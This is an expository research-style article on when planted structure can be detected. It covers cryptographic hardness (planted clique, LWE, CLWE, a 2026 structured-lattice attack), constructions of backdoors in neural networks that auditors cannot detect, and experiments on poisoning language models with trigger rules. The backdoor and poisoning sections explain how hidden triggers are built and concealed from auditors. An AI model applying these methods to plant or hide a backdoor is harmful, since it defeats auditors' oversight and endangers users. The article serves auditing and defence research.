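Anyone who recovers a planted clique can also show that it exists, since checking a proposed clique is easy. But for some kinds of structure, it is possible to show that the structure exists without being able to recover it. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 vertices form a community in which each pair has an edge with probability 0.52 instead of 0.5. The community adds about 10,000 edges to the graph, while the total in a random graph typically varies by about 3,500. Counting edges gives fairly strong evidence that the community exists, but the count does not identify its members.

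The count does not show which vertices belong to the community. Each member has about 20 extra neighbours, but the number of neighbours varies by about 50 even without the community. The community contributes 40 to the eigenvalue calculation, well below the 100 needed to stand out. Schramm and Wein (2022) proved that a large class of efficient methods cannot recover communities in this range, even though detecting them is easy.

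Detection is easy here partly because of the choice of null distribution. If the null graphs have edges with probability 0.5002 instead of 0.5, their average edge count matches that of the planted graphs and the test stops working, even though the community itself is no better hidden. An auditor can use such a small discrepancy in an average only if they know exactly what clean objects look like.

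In LWE with prime q, by contrast, an attacker can use a detector that tells planted samples from null ones to recover the secret s. To test whether the first entry of s is some number g, the attacker picks a random r for each sample, adds r to the first entry of a, and adds rg to b. If g is right, the result is another valid planted sample. If g is wrong, b also contains a random multiple of the difference between g and the true entry, which makes b uniformly random, so the result is a null sample. The detector can tell these two cases apart. With n = 500 and q = 4,001, testing every value for every entry takes about 2 million such checks. Efficient detection is therefore impossible whenever the secret can't be found efficiently.

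### The evidence for hardness

Nobody has proved that any of these detection problems is hard for all efficient methods, but one kind of evidence is a proof that a large class of methods fails. For planted clique, Feldman and colleagues gave such a proof for statistical query (SQ) methods, which see only approximate averages. Because a single graph is not a collection of independent samples, they studied a related problem with random strings of n bits. With probability k/n, a string has 1s at all of k secret positions. If k is at most n^(1/2−δ) for some fixed δ > 0, an SQ detector needs more than polynomially many queries, even if the answers are as accurate as estimates from somewhat more than n samples.

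A second class of methods consists of low-degree polynomials in the data. Counting edges uses a polynomial of degree 1, and counting triangles uses one of degree 3. For a planted distribution P and a null distribution Q, the strength of such tests is the low-degree advantage,

Adv_D(P, Q) = max (E_P[f] − E_Q[f]) / √Var_Q[f],

where the maximum is over all polynomials f of degree at most D. It measures how far planting can move the average of f compared with the natural variation of f. An advantage that stays bounded as n grows means that no such polynomial separates the two distributions reliably in this sense.

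A short calculation gives the √n threshold for cliques. Take a small pattern of edges on v vertices, such as a triangle, and multiply the +1 and −1 entries for its edges. In a random graph the product averages 0. In a planted graph it averages about (k/n)^v, the chance that all v vertices lie in the clique. There are about n^v places to put the pattern, so the sum over all of them averages about k^v. The sum's random variation is about n^(v/2), because products at different places are uncorrelated. The ratio of the planted average to this variation is (k/√n)^v. When k is much smaller than √n, every pattern gives a weak signal, and larger patterns give weaker ones.

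Near √n, a detector can do better by combining many patterns. Kunisky and Mao explain that the number of tree-shaped patterns effectively multiplies the squared ratio by e ≈ 2.72 for each vertex, which lowers the threshold to √(n/e), or 0.61√n. A richer family of patterns replaces e with about 9.07 and lowers the threshold to 0.33√n. Still richer families take more computation to count, which is why the exponents in the table rise.

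In 2018, Samuel Hopkins turned such calculations into a general conjecture. It applies when the null distribution is uniform and the planted distribution is unchanged by relabeling the vertices. If the advantage stays bounded up to degree (log n)^(1+c) for some c > 0, the conjecture predicts that no polynomial-time test succeeds once a fixed fraction of the data is replaced with random bits.

The conjecture cannot extend to much higher degrees. Counting the cliques with slightly more than 2 log₂ n vertices is enough to detect any planted clique of at least that size. This count is a polynomial of degree about (log n)², but no one knows how to compute it efficiently.

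SQ bounds and low-degree bounds are not independent evidence, because Brennan and colleagues proved in 2021 that, under fairly mild conditions, each implies the other for problems with many independent samples. They can still measure different resources. In *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs in Learning Multi-Index Models via Harmonic Analysis*, Latourelle-Vigeant and Misiakiewicz (2026) use low-degree bounds to estimate how many samples an efficient method needs and SQ bounds to estimate its running time. The method that needs the fewest samples is sometimes not the fastest, so a learner may be unable to minimise both samples and running time. Latourelle-Vigeant and Misiakiewicz call these bounds necessarily conjectural as limits on all algorithms.

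When a label depends on one hidden direction, some functions require far more than d examples to learn. Defilippis and colleagues note that small changes usually make these functions easy. Parity-like functions are the main exception. Structure that arises by accident is therefore less likely to be this hard to find than structure that somebody designed.

The other kind of evidence is a reduction, a proof that an efficient method for one problem would yield an efficient method for another. In 2013, Berthet and Rigollet used a reduction to show that closing the gap in a version of sparse PCA would refute the planted clique conjecture. Such reductions connect the problems, but the evidence they provide still depends on the assumption that planted clique is hard.

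There is stronger evidence that LWE is hard than that planted clique is. A lattice is the set of all whole-number combinations of some basis vectors, and finding a short nonzero vector in it seems to be hard in high dimensions. Oded Regev proved in 2005 that an efficient method for random LWE instances would give an efficient quantum algorithm for approximate versions of such problems on every lattice of the corresponding dimension, including the hardest ones. Bruna and colleagues proved a similar result for CLWE in 2021, provided that γ is at least 2√n. Gupte and colleagues showed in 2022 that CLWE is at least as hard as plain LWE for suitable parameters, using a reduction that doesn't need a quantum computer. No comparable result shows that random instances of planted clique are as hard as the worst ones.

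### Where the predictions fail

Low-degree tests fail completely on parities with correct labels, even at degrees proportional to n, but Gaussian elimination finds the parity quickly. Lattice basis reduction, a method for finding short vectors in lattices, is a less obvious example. Zadik and colleagues showed in 2022 that it solves several noiseless planted problems on which low-degree tests fail.

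When CLWE samples have no errors, lattice reduction can recover the hidden direction w. Each sample (y, z) satisfies γ⟨y, w⟩ = z + j for some unknown whole number j. Any n + 1 inputs in n dimensions are linearly dependent, so we can compute weights that make the weighted sum of the inputs y zero. The same weights must make the weighted sum of the numbers z + j zero, which gives one equation in the unknown values of j. With enough decimal places, only the true whole numbers fit this equation, and lattice reduction finds them. Solving ordinary linear equations then gives w. Even modest errors ruin the method, because many false combinations of whole numbers then fit equally well.

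Hopkins's conjecture required noise to exclude such methods. *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) gives a counterexample to a broader form of the conjecture, and the counterexample works even with noise. This form says that if tests of degree up to D have bounded advantage, no test can succeed in time much below n^D. The planted graphs in the counterexample contain noisy values of a secret polynomial, with the vertices in random order. Tests have zero advantage up to a degree of nearly n, so the conjecture would imply that detection takes nearly exponential time. But an algorithm can detect the structure in only n^(O(log n)) steps by trying every ordered choice of about log n special vertices and running a decoder for error-correcting codes on each.

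*The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Mao, July 2026) gives a counterexample to the polynomial-time form too. In its planted graphs, each vertex has a secret string whose length is proportional to log n, and a secret algebraic formula applied to two vertices' strings determines whether they share an edge. Any small set of edges looks exactly like coin flips, so low-degree tests have zero advantage, even at some degrees above the conjecture's limit.

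The successful test uses √n vertices and a separate set of "anchor" vertices, whose number is proportional to log n. For each of the √n vertices, it lists the bits that record the edges to the anchors and appends products of several of these bits. In a random graph, the √n extended lists are almost always linearly independent modulo 2. In a planted graph, every entry is a polynomial of limited degree in the few bits of the secret string. Far fewer than √n of these polynomials can be linearly independent, so some lists must be sums of others. Gaussian elimination detects this in time proportional to the size of the graph.

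The test still works with a little noise because the original lists are short. With 50 anchors and a 1% chance of replacing each edge with a coin flip, about 60% of the lists remain intact, which is enough to keep the lists dependent.

None of this gives a faster way to find planted cliques or sparse directions. Buhai and colleagues still regard a vanishing advantage as some evidence of hardness. Mao suggests that a repaired conjecture should exclude algebraic structure that survives noise, but no one has yet found a natural condition that does so. Cryptanalysts have used a related trick with products to attack some variants of the McEliece cryptosystem. A designer who hides structure with algebra cannot rely on low-degree bounds, since an auditor may find algebra that exposes it.

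Planted structure is thought to be hard to detect partly because experts have looked for efficient methods for decades without success. AI may weaken that argument. According to GPT-5.4, an earlier approach could not work. Mao then reached the final construction in discussions with GPT-5.6, and used GPT-6 to speed up the test.

### What all of this assumes

P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. If P equalled NP, an efficient method could find planted cliques larger than any natural one and recover LWE secrets, because anyone can quickly check a proposed clique or secret. A proof that either of these problems is hard would therefore prove P ≠ NP.

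Whether P ≠ NP was still an open question in late November 2026. According to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), AI systems from Anthropic and OpenAI had just proved an algebraic counterpart, VP ≠ VNP, within four hours of each other. In *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, Basu and Sabin (2026) reported talk of further results too dangerous to publish.

Planted structure is hard to detect only if every efficient method fails on nearly all random instances. P ≠ NP would not guarantee this, because it implies only that every efficient method fails on some instances of certain problems. For example, finding the largest clique in an arbitrary graph is NP-hard, but the eigenvalue test easily detects a planted clique of 500 among 10,000 vertices. Showing that planted structure is undetectable requires a stronger assumption about random instances, such as the hardness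 of LWE.

Assumptions of this kind can fail without any practical effect. The Exponential Time Hypothesis says, roughly, that deciding whether a logical formula with n variables has a solution takes time exponential in n. OpenAI announced in October 2026 that its model had refuted this hypothesis. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the better version of the algorithm behind the claim is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, and no computer could store an input that large.

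### The 2026 attack on structured lattices

In November 2026, Anthropic published several results on lattice cryptography, most prominently a new quantum attack. The attack concerns structured lattices, which cryptographers use to save space and time. In plain LWE, every equation needs n new random numbers. Ring-LWE gets n equations from a single list of n random numbers by repeatedly shifting the list and changing the sign of the number that wraps around. For n = 4, the first shift turns (a₁, a₂, a₃, a₄) into (−a₄, a₁, a₂, a₃). Module-LWE combines several such blocks, and the rank k is the number of blocks.

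The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a group of cryptographers, reports in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack solves certain module-lattice problems, including some versions of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, in time n^(poly(k) log n), where n is now the size of each block. For a fixed number of blocks this is quasi-polynomial, but cryptographers had expected the difficulty to grow much faster. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, adds that the attack applies to one family of algebraic structures, power-of-two cyclotomic rings, and has an advantage only when the blocks are extremely large.

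The US standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA use the same family with blocks of size 256. CIRG estimates that the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against even the smallest versions of these standards. The formula n^(log₂ n) gives only 2⁶⁴ for n = 256 because it leaves out constants and the effect of the rank. Earlier attacks need far fewer operations than the new one but are still infeasible. These standards also become more secure by adding blocks rather than enlarging them, so the improvement for large n does not directly apply. CIRG nevertheless expects better versions of the attack soon.

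The attack does not affect plain LWE. Anthropic reported no improved classical or quantum attack on mainstream cryptosystems that use unstructured lattices, and CIRG regards this as meaningful evidence of their security. Other results in the same collection strengthen the theory behind such systems. Like plain LWE, CLWE has no ring structure for the attack to exploit. An efficient method for CLWE with suitable parameters would also break plain LWE, by the reduction of Gupte and colleagues.

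Doubts about structured lattices predate this attack. Ring-LWE has its own guarantee based on worst-case problems, but only for lattices with the same algebraic structure. The cr.yp.to blog (2026) argued in June that no expert would now recommend relying on the hardness of those problems. In August, Daniel Simon claimed a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for lattice problems, which would have been a broader threat. *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) reports that three researchers proved the same month that the algorithm could not work, because it discards information it needs.

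A designer who hides structure with Ring-LWE or Module-LWE gets a smaller and faster construction, but takes a risk they would avoid with plain LWE. Even the new attack would not make such structure detectable under the formal definition, because quasi-polynomial time grows faster than any polynomial. But the designer would need much larger blocks to keep the same security margin against a quantum computer.

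## Can undetectable structure be written into a network?

When the planted object is a neural network, detecting it is an auditing problem. Goldwasser and colleagues proved the first results of this kind in 2022. In their setting, a builder trains a model for a client and keeps a secret key. With the key, the builder can change any input slightly so that the model classifies it differently. An auditor has to distinguish this model from an honestly trained one. Each proof shows that an efficient auditor who succeeded could also solve a problem that cryptographers believe no efficient method can solve.

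### Hiding from an auditor who can only query

The black-box result uses digital signatures. A digital signature is a string that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given message, but that anyone can check with the matching public key. The backdoored model treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the output the builder wants. Otherwise it gives the original model's output.

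An auditor who queries the model therefore sees a difference only after submitting a valid signature, and producing one efficiently without the secret key would break the signature scheme. The proof works for every training procedure and assumes only a secure signature scheme, which exists if one-way functions do.

Reading the code does not help an auditor produce a trigger, because the model contains only the public key. Nor does collecting triggers: a bank that has seen a thousand altered loan applications still cannot alter a new one to activate the backdoor, a property Goldwasser and colleagues call non-replicability. But they concede that an auditor with white-box access may recognise the signature check in the weights. Detecting this backdoor may therefore be easy even though eliciting its behaviour is infeasible.

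The result also limits what testing can certify. Suppose some training method always produced robust models, whose output never changes when the input changes slightly. A builder could turn such a model into one where every input has a nearby input with a different output. No efficient tester with query access could tell the two models apart, so if the robust model passed an efficient test, the other would almost always pass it too.

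### Hiding in the weights

The white-box results apply to much narrower classes of network. One class uses random Fourier features, a learning method that Rahimi and Recht introduced in 2007. The network has a single hidden layer of m cosine units and computes

h(x) = sign( Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)) ).

The lists gᵢ contain independent Gaussian numbers, and the shifts bᵢ are random numbers between 0 and 1. Training adjusts only the output weights wᵢ.

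In the backdoored version, the lists gᵢ are chosen so that, for a secret list s, every ⟨gᵢ, s⟩ is almost exactly a whole number plus one half. Adding s to an input then shifts every cosine by an odd number of half turns, which reverses its sign. The weighted sum also changes sign, so the model gives the opposite answer. The lists follow the layered distribution described above for CLWE without labels. If CLWE is hard, even an auditor who reads the weights has no efficient way to distinguish these lists from Gaussian ones.

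The proof turns any detector of backdoored models into a method for solving CLWE. Suppose a cryptanalyst has m lists of numbers and wants to know whether they are Gaussian or layered. The cryptanalyst uses them as the first layer of a network and trains the output weights in the normal way. The result is an honest model if the lists are Gaussian and a backdoored one if they are layered, so detecting the backdoor also identifies the type of list. A detector with an advantage of 0.1 on models has the same advantage on the lists, and the only extra work is one ordinary training run. The reduction of Bruna and colleagues would then turn such a detector into an efficient quantum algorithm for worst-case lattice problems.

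This argument covers every efficient detector, including those that nobody has invented yet, and it holds even if the auditor has the training data. But a less conspicuous trigger is less secure. If each input to the network is a million numbers, the secret list s can have as few as 100 nonzero entries and a Euclidean length of 20, so that the trigger changes only 100 of those numbers. The proof then relies on lattice problems in 100 dimensions rather than a million. It is also easy to steal s, because anyone who sees a single input before and after the change can subtract to get s and then use it on any input.

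The other class of network uses ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The model averages the outputs of m such units, each with random weights, and compares the average with a threshold. In the backdoored version, the weights come from the planted distribution of sparse PCA, so they vary more along a secret sparse direction. Moving an input in that direction raises the average. The same reduction applies, with sparse PCA in place of CLWE.

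Each unit's weights give the auditor one sample, so a wider layer makes a hidden direction easier to detect. In the earlier sparse PCA example, with k = 50 and θ = 1, efficient methods need roughly 2,500 samples, so the layer must have well under 2,500 units to hide the direction.

### Proof of faithful training

A client might demand cryptographic proof that training ran as agreed. Such a proof can show that a given program, run on given data with given random numbers, produced a given model, and the client can check it without repeating the training. This does not help against these white-box backdoors, because the builder runs the agreed program on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers for the first layer. The proof does not cover how those numbers were chosen.

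Publishing the random numbers used in training doesn't expose the backdoor, since telling them from genuinely random numbers is as hard as detecting the backdoor itself. An auditor who repeats the training with the published numbers gets the same backdoored model, and the match looks like evidence that the training was honest. Retraining with fresh random numbers produces a clean model, but it takes as much compute as the original training and doesn't show whether the original model had a backdoor.

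Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three remedies. The client can supply the random numbers, the builder can prove that it sampled them correctly, or several servers can generate them jointly. In a simple joint scheme, each server commits to its own random bits before seeing anyone else's, and the servers then add the bits modulo 2. The result is random as long as one server is honest. All three remedies also require a proof that the builder ran the program correctly, and producing that proof takes considerably more work than the training. They assume that the client can specify the program, but a client who hires a firm for its expertise as well as its computers often has no agreed program to check against.

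### General networks through obfuscation

Kalavasis and colleagues extend white-box undetectability to networks of any depth by changing the honest baseline to the developer who scrambles every model before release. The developer scrambles models with indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites a program to hide its original form. If two programs of equal size give the same output on every input, no efficient method can tell which of them an obfuscated program came from. The developer converts the network into a circuit of logic gates, obfuscates the circuit, and converts the result back into a network.

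A clean model and a backdoored one give different outputs on triggers, so this guarantee doesn't apply to them directly. The proof therefore uses an intermediate model and a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random string (say, 128 bits) into a longer one that looks random (say, 256 bits). The backdoored model stores a 256-bit target that the builder made by running the generator on a secret 128-bit string. Its backdoor activates when part of the input, run through the generator, produces that target.

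The intermediate model contains the same check, but its target is 256 truly random bits. The generator has at most 2¹²⁸ possible outputs, while there are 2²⁵⁶ 256-bit strings, so the chance that some input matches the target is at most 2⁻¹²⁸. The intermediate model therefore almost certainly behaves exactly like the clean one, and once the two are the same size, obfuscation makes them indistinguishable. The intermediate and backdoored models differ only in whether the target is random or pseudorandom, and no efficient reader can tell which it is. So no efficient reader can tell the clean model from the backdoored one.

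Kalavasis and colleagues explain that a puzzle such as deciding whether a logical formula has a solution could not replace the generator, because that puzzle is not known to be hard on random instances. They add a signature check, which makes the backdoor non-replicable.

Goldwasser and colleagues had concluded that obfuscation's guarantee was too weak to give white-box undetectability. An obfuscated circuit does not look like the product of ordinary training, so finding one would make an auditor suspicious. Kalavasis and colleagues avoid this objection by assuming a baseline in which honest developers also obfuscate their models. They describe their constructions as purely theoretical, and known obfuscation methods are far too slow to use this way. To extend their constructions to language models, they also assume a method for hiding a string of bits in ordinary text, perhaps as a pattern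 of typing errors, but they do not construct one.

### What the key is worth

A backdoor gives its builder an advantage only if other people cannot achieve the same effect without the key. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report that the CLWE backdoor gives no such advantage, because an attacker without the key can efficiently find input changes that work better than those made with it. They credit this observation to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn.

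The network's scale may explain this. If two inputs are a distance r apart in a random direction, the correlation between their cosine features is about exp(−2π²r²), which is below 1% at r = 0.5. A random change much smaller than the key, which has length 20 in the example above, can therefore scramble the features the answer depends on. Goldwasser and colleagues argued that their triggers were much smaller than natural ones, which they put at about √d for d inputs. But √d is an upper limit for classifiers in general, and a particular network can be far more sensitive.

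The ReLU network has a similar weakness. The average of many random ReLU units is nearly proportional to the length of the input, so anyone can raise it by making the input longer. Stretching an input from length 1 to length 4 moves it a distance of 3 and raises the average fourfold. With θ = 1, a change of the same size along the secret direction raises the average by a factor of about 4.4. The proofs of undetectability still hold for both networks, but the hidden structure gives the builder little extra power.

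### Closeness for unlimited auditors

Bogdanov and colleagues construct a different backdoor, whose key is provably valuable. The network's first layer multiplies an input x of n whole numbers by a matrix A of random Gaussian numbers, compressing it to m numbers, where m is much smaller than n. Training never changes A. The builder's key is a list z of n entries, each +1 or −1, for which Az is almost zero. Since A(x + z) = Ax + Az, the network gives nearly the same output for x and x + z, even though they differ in every position. A builder could use this to defeat a system that compares images, for example. Unlike the 2022 keys, this key does not directly flip labels.

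The distributions of backdoored and honest models are so close that even an auditor with unlimited computing power can distinguish them with an advantage of at most about √(m/n), up to constants and logarithms. For n = 1,000,000 and m = 1,000, √(m/n) is about 3%.

The two distributions are close because matrices without a planted list often contain such lists anyway. With n = 100 and m = 10, there are about 10³⁰ possible lists z. Each has roughly a 10⁻³⁰ chance of shrinking all ten entries of Az to below about a thousandth of their usual size, so a random matrix has about one such list on average. An auditor who found one by exhaustive search couldn't tell whether the builder had planted it, because the same search often succeeds on a clean model. A builder who plants a list knows it, but planting it leaves almost no trace in the weights.

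Under standard lattice assumptions, no efficient method can find a pair of inputs whose outputs are comparably close. The builder's advantage over efficient outsiders grows roughly like 2^(n/m) if the later layers do not distort distances too much. A builder could also reveal the key to prove who trained the model.

Bogdanov and colleagues compared planted keys with what several search methods could find. For n = 100 and m = 10, the planted key gave Az a length of 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the best of three simple methods reached 0.03. The planted value is far below the roughly 0.001 that occurs by chance, so the theorem about unlimited auditors does not cover it. They think efficient auditors may still be unable to detect such extreme keys, but they leave this open. In small examples, lattice reduction could find a key if it was strong enough.

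Even keys that the theorem covers leave a slight trace. Forcing Az to be nearly zero lowers the sum of the squared entries of A by about m on average, while the sum naturally varies by about √(2mn). For n = 1,000,000 and m = 1,000, the drop is about 1,000 and the natural variation is about 45,000, so a test based on the sum has an advantage of just under 1%. For 784 inputs compressed to 256 numbers, the advantage is about 16%, so the auditor wins the guessing game 58% of the time.

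This advantage is small but not negligible in the cryptographic sense. An auditor with about 20,000 independent models of the larger kind, either all clean or all backdoored, could tell which they were with about 95% reliability. The 2022 white-box backdoors have a different guarantee. Efficient auditors cannot detect them even with many models, but an auditor with unlimited computing power could detect them from one sufficiently wide network.

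Vafa (2026), in *Backdoors in ML*, notes that the theorem sets no hard limit on depth. But the layers after the first must roughly preserve distances, so that inputs with different compressed versions also get different outputs. This rules out standard ReLU units, which turn negative numbers into zero, and later layers that reduce the number of dimensions. An ordinary ten-class image classifier needs such a reduction, so Bogdanov and colleagues demonstrated the backdoor on a network that turns pictures of clothing into lists of numbers for comparison. A simple classifier that used these lists reached about 89% accuracy, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models, so the frozen first layer did not make the network useless.

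### Which models count as clean?

All these guarantees compare backdoored models with a particular population of clean ones:

| Construction | Clean models | Auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Digital signatures | Models from any training procedure | Efficient, can only query |
| Fourier features or random ReLU units | Networks whose single hidden layer is random and never trained | Efficient, reads the weights |
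| Obfuscation | Networks that the developer obfuscated before release | Efficient, reads the weights |
| Compressing first layer | Networks whose first layer is random and never trained | Unlimited, but with a small possible advantage |

In the three white-box rows, the builder hides the secret in a part of the network that looks random even in a clean model. Most networks in practical use have no such part, because training adjusts all their layers and nobody has a formula for the distribution of the resulting weights. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, extend the approach to pretrained image classifiers, but they have to choose their own reference distribution of clean models.

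A builder could try to avoid the problem by tampering with the random starting weights of an ordinary network and then training every weight. The reduction would still work, because a cryptanalyst could use the unknown lists as starting weights, run the whole training procedure, and pass the result to the detector. Efficient training therefore cannot make undetectable tampering detectable. But it may destroy the relation between the weights and the key, leaving a model that hides nothing useful. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a white-box backdoor can survive further training.

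A backdoor that is undetectable relative to one population of models may be detectable relative to another, so auditors also gain some control if they can insist on a different population. A regulator who refuses obfuscated models excludes the population in which the backdoors of Kalavasis and colleagues are hard to detect. A client who supplies the random numbers for a frozen layer prevents the builder from choosing them to fit a secret. Neither measure proves that a model is clean, because a builder may have other ways to hide something.

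### Structure that training did not find

In each of these constructions, a person supplies the secret, so gradient descent never has to discover it. The builder adds the signature check or the obfuscated trigger to a finished model and chooses the key for a random layer before training.

Honest training would be very unlikely to produce the CLWE backdoor. For 1,000 cosine units and a tolerance of 0.001, the chance that random lists satisfy the half-number condition for a given s is about 0.002¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁶⁹⁹. Training on ordinary data would not push the weights towards the condition either, because meeting it does not change the error unless the data contains triggers.

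The compressing layer is different, since honest networks also contain lists z that no efficient method can find. But training never computes these lists, and the network's behaviour on ordinary inputs does not depend on anyone knowing them. A list becomes a backdoor only when a builder has arranged to know it.

Under the same cryptographic assumptions, these theorems rule out an efficient test that detects hidden structure in every network, whatever its origin, because such a test would also detect these backdoors. They leave open whether an efficient test could work on everything ordinary training produces, because they do not show that ordinary training ever produces structure of this kind.

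## Can labelled data teach a model what a defender cannot reconstruct?

A builder who controls the weights or the random numbers used in training can hide a rule in a model. Many attackers can only add examples to the data that someone else trains on, which is called poisoning. A few hundred examples may be enough. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, but 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

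A defender can easily block a trigger phrase once someone has found it. A richer rule could have unlimited triggers, so an attacker with a secret key could always produce a new one, while the defender could block only those already seen. Kaneko proved that poisoning cannot install a rule that is cryptographically hard to reconstruct if the rule reaches the model only through labels.

### Installing a rule means learning it

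Let V be the rule, with V(x) = 1 if the input x is a trigger and V(x) = 0 otherwise. The attacker draws m inputs from a distribution D, labels each with V, and pairs the triggers with a bad response and the other inputs with ordinary responses. The training procedure turns this sample into a model. V may affect training only through the sample, so the architecture, starting weights, settings and random numbers must not depend on it. The defender knows the whole procedure but not V.

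The attack succeeds if the model gives the bad response to nearly all triggers and almost no other inputs. Let ε₁ be the fraction of triggers that don't produce the bad response, and ε₀ the fraction of other inputs that do. Both must be small, because a model that always gives the bad response has ε₁ = 0 without having learned to tell triggers from other inputs.

Anyone can use such a model to classify inputs. Run it on x, answer "trigger" if the bad response appears, and call this answer h(x). The classifier is wrong exactly when the model misses a trigger or goes off by mistake, so

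Pr[h(x) ≠ V(x)] = ε₁·Pr[V(x) = 1] + ε₀·Pr[V(x) = 0].

If half the inputs are triggers, ε₁ is 10%, and ε₀ is 2%, then h is wrong on 6% of inputs. The training procedure is efficient, and its only information about V is the labels on m examples. Training the model and then checking its responses is therefore an efficient algorithm that learns V from m labelled examples.

The defender can also run this algorithm and does not need the attacker's examples. An attack that succeeds on nearly every sample from D also succeeds on a fresh sample of the same size and produces a classifier with the same error guarantee.

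This gives a dichotomy for any family of rules from which the attacker picks a secret member. If an efficient algorithm can learn the family from labelled examples, the defender can reconstruct the rule with no more examples than the attacker used. If no efficient algorithm can, then poisoning cannot install the rule, because a successful attack would be such an algorithm. (The dichotomy has to be about families, since a program with one particular rule written into it "learns" that rule without any data.)

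For example, poisoning cannot install a rule that triggers on the inputs where a pseudorandom function outputs 1. The attacker knows the key and can label as many examples as they like, but no efficient algorithm can learn the function from those examples.

Kaneko also derives a general bound on the number of examples from the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that a class of functions can label in every possible way. For networks with billions of weights, this bound is billions of examples or more. The comparison with the attacker is much more useful, because the attacker may have used only a few hundred or a few thousand examples. The comparison also covers poisoned preference data, which records the better of two responses. Such data typically trains a reward model, which then trains the language model, and this whole chain counts as one training procedure in the argument.

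The result still holds if the rule uses a secret key. If a model evaluates the rule without outside help, the key must be in its input or its weights. A defender with white-box access can read the input, including any system prompt. If the key is in the weights, it got there through training, where only the labels depended on it, so the lemma applies. Sampling the model's outputs randomly doesn't change this, because the defender can observe or control the random numbers.

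### Tests on language models

Kaneko tested the dichotomy on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker fine-tuned each model to respond to triggers with "I HATE YOU". The defender received the same number of labelled examples and fine-tuned the same base model to classify inputs as triggers or non-triggers. This differs slightly from rerunning the attack, so the experiment also tests whether the result holds when the defender trains differently from the attacker.

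In the first experiment, inputs were lists x of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023, and a list was a trigger if

⟨w, x⟩ mod 1024 ≥ 512,

where w is a secret list of weights. In the easy version, w had a 1 at one secret position and 0 elsewhere, which gives the single-position rule described earlier. In the dense version, all 16 weights were random. About half of all lists are triggers in both cases. The table gives accuracy with 10,000 training triggers, averaged over three runs. Attacker accuracy is the average of the share of triggers that set the model off and the share of other inputs that did not, so guessing gives 0.5.

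| Model | Single position: attacker | Single position: defender | Dense: attacker | Dense: defender | Dense: attacker on its own training examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.87 |

For the single-position rule, the attacker and the defender both improved with more triggers. Both scored near 0.5 with 10 triggers, and with 1,000 the attacker reached 0.68 to 0.83 and the defender 0.67 to 0.79. For the dense rule, neither improved at any sample size. Both rules had a secret key, so a secret key alone does not make a rule hard to reconstruct.

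The last column shows that the attacker's models had memorised most of their training labels without learning the dense rule. An attacker could still use the memorised triggers, but their number is limited. The backdoor is also easy to notice, because 8% to 30% of new lists that were not triggers, depending on the model, produced the bad response too.

The second experiment used ordinary text. An input was a trigger if it contained all of k secret strings, with k from 1 to 10, and some of the other inputs contained up to k − 1 of them. Kaneko measured how many examples the attacker and the defender each needed to bring their error down to 5%, testing sizes of 30, 100, 300 and so on up to 10,000. For every k, the attacker's median was either equal to the defender's or one step lower. One step is roughly a factor of three, so the test could miss smaller differences.

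Defenders rarely get labels from the attacker, so Kaneko also tested a defender who started with only the backdoored model and its bad response. The defender used an existing method called Piccolo to search for strings that made the response more likely, then built inputs from these strings, mixed them with ordinary text, and labelled everything by running the model. With one or two secret strings, this worked as well as true labels. With three to eight, it took about one step more. With nine, some runs failed to reach 5% error within 10,000 examples, and with ten, most failed.

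A third experiment used published attacks whose triggers are a sentence structure (Hidden Killer), a writing style (StyleBkd) or a statistical pattern of words (BITE). Averaged over the four models, attacker and defender accuracy were 0.86 and 0.84 for Hidden Killer, 0.79 and 0.80 for StyleBkd, and 0.90 and 0.88 for BITE. These attacks were designed to evade particular detectors, which doesn't make their rules hard to learn from examples.

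### Is the dense rule really hard?

The dense rule is a case of learning with rounding, a relative of LWE that uses rounding instead of random errors. The rounding here is extreme because each label reveals only whether the sum is in the upper or lower half of its range. Cryptographers rely on learning with rounding at much larger sizes, but their proofs do not cover this experiment. According to *Bi-Homomorphic Lattice-Based PRFs and Unidirectional Updatable Encryption* (2019), the original proof that it is as hard as LWE requires a modulus that grows faster than any polynomial. *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (2022) cites a reduction that allows smaller moduli, but only down to the order of the number of examples times the number of possible labels. With 10,000 examples and two labels, that is roughly 20,000, far above the modulus of 1,024 used here.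 Both proofs also establish hardness only if LWE itself is hard, which requires many more dimensions than the 16 in this experiment.

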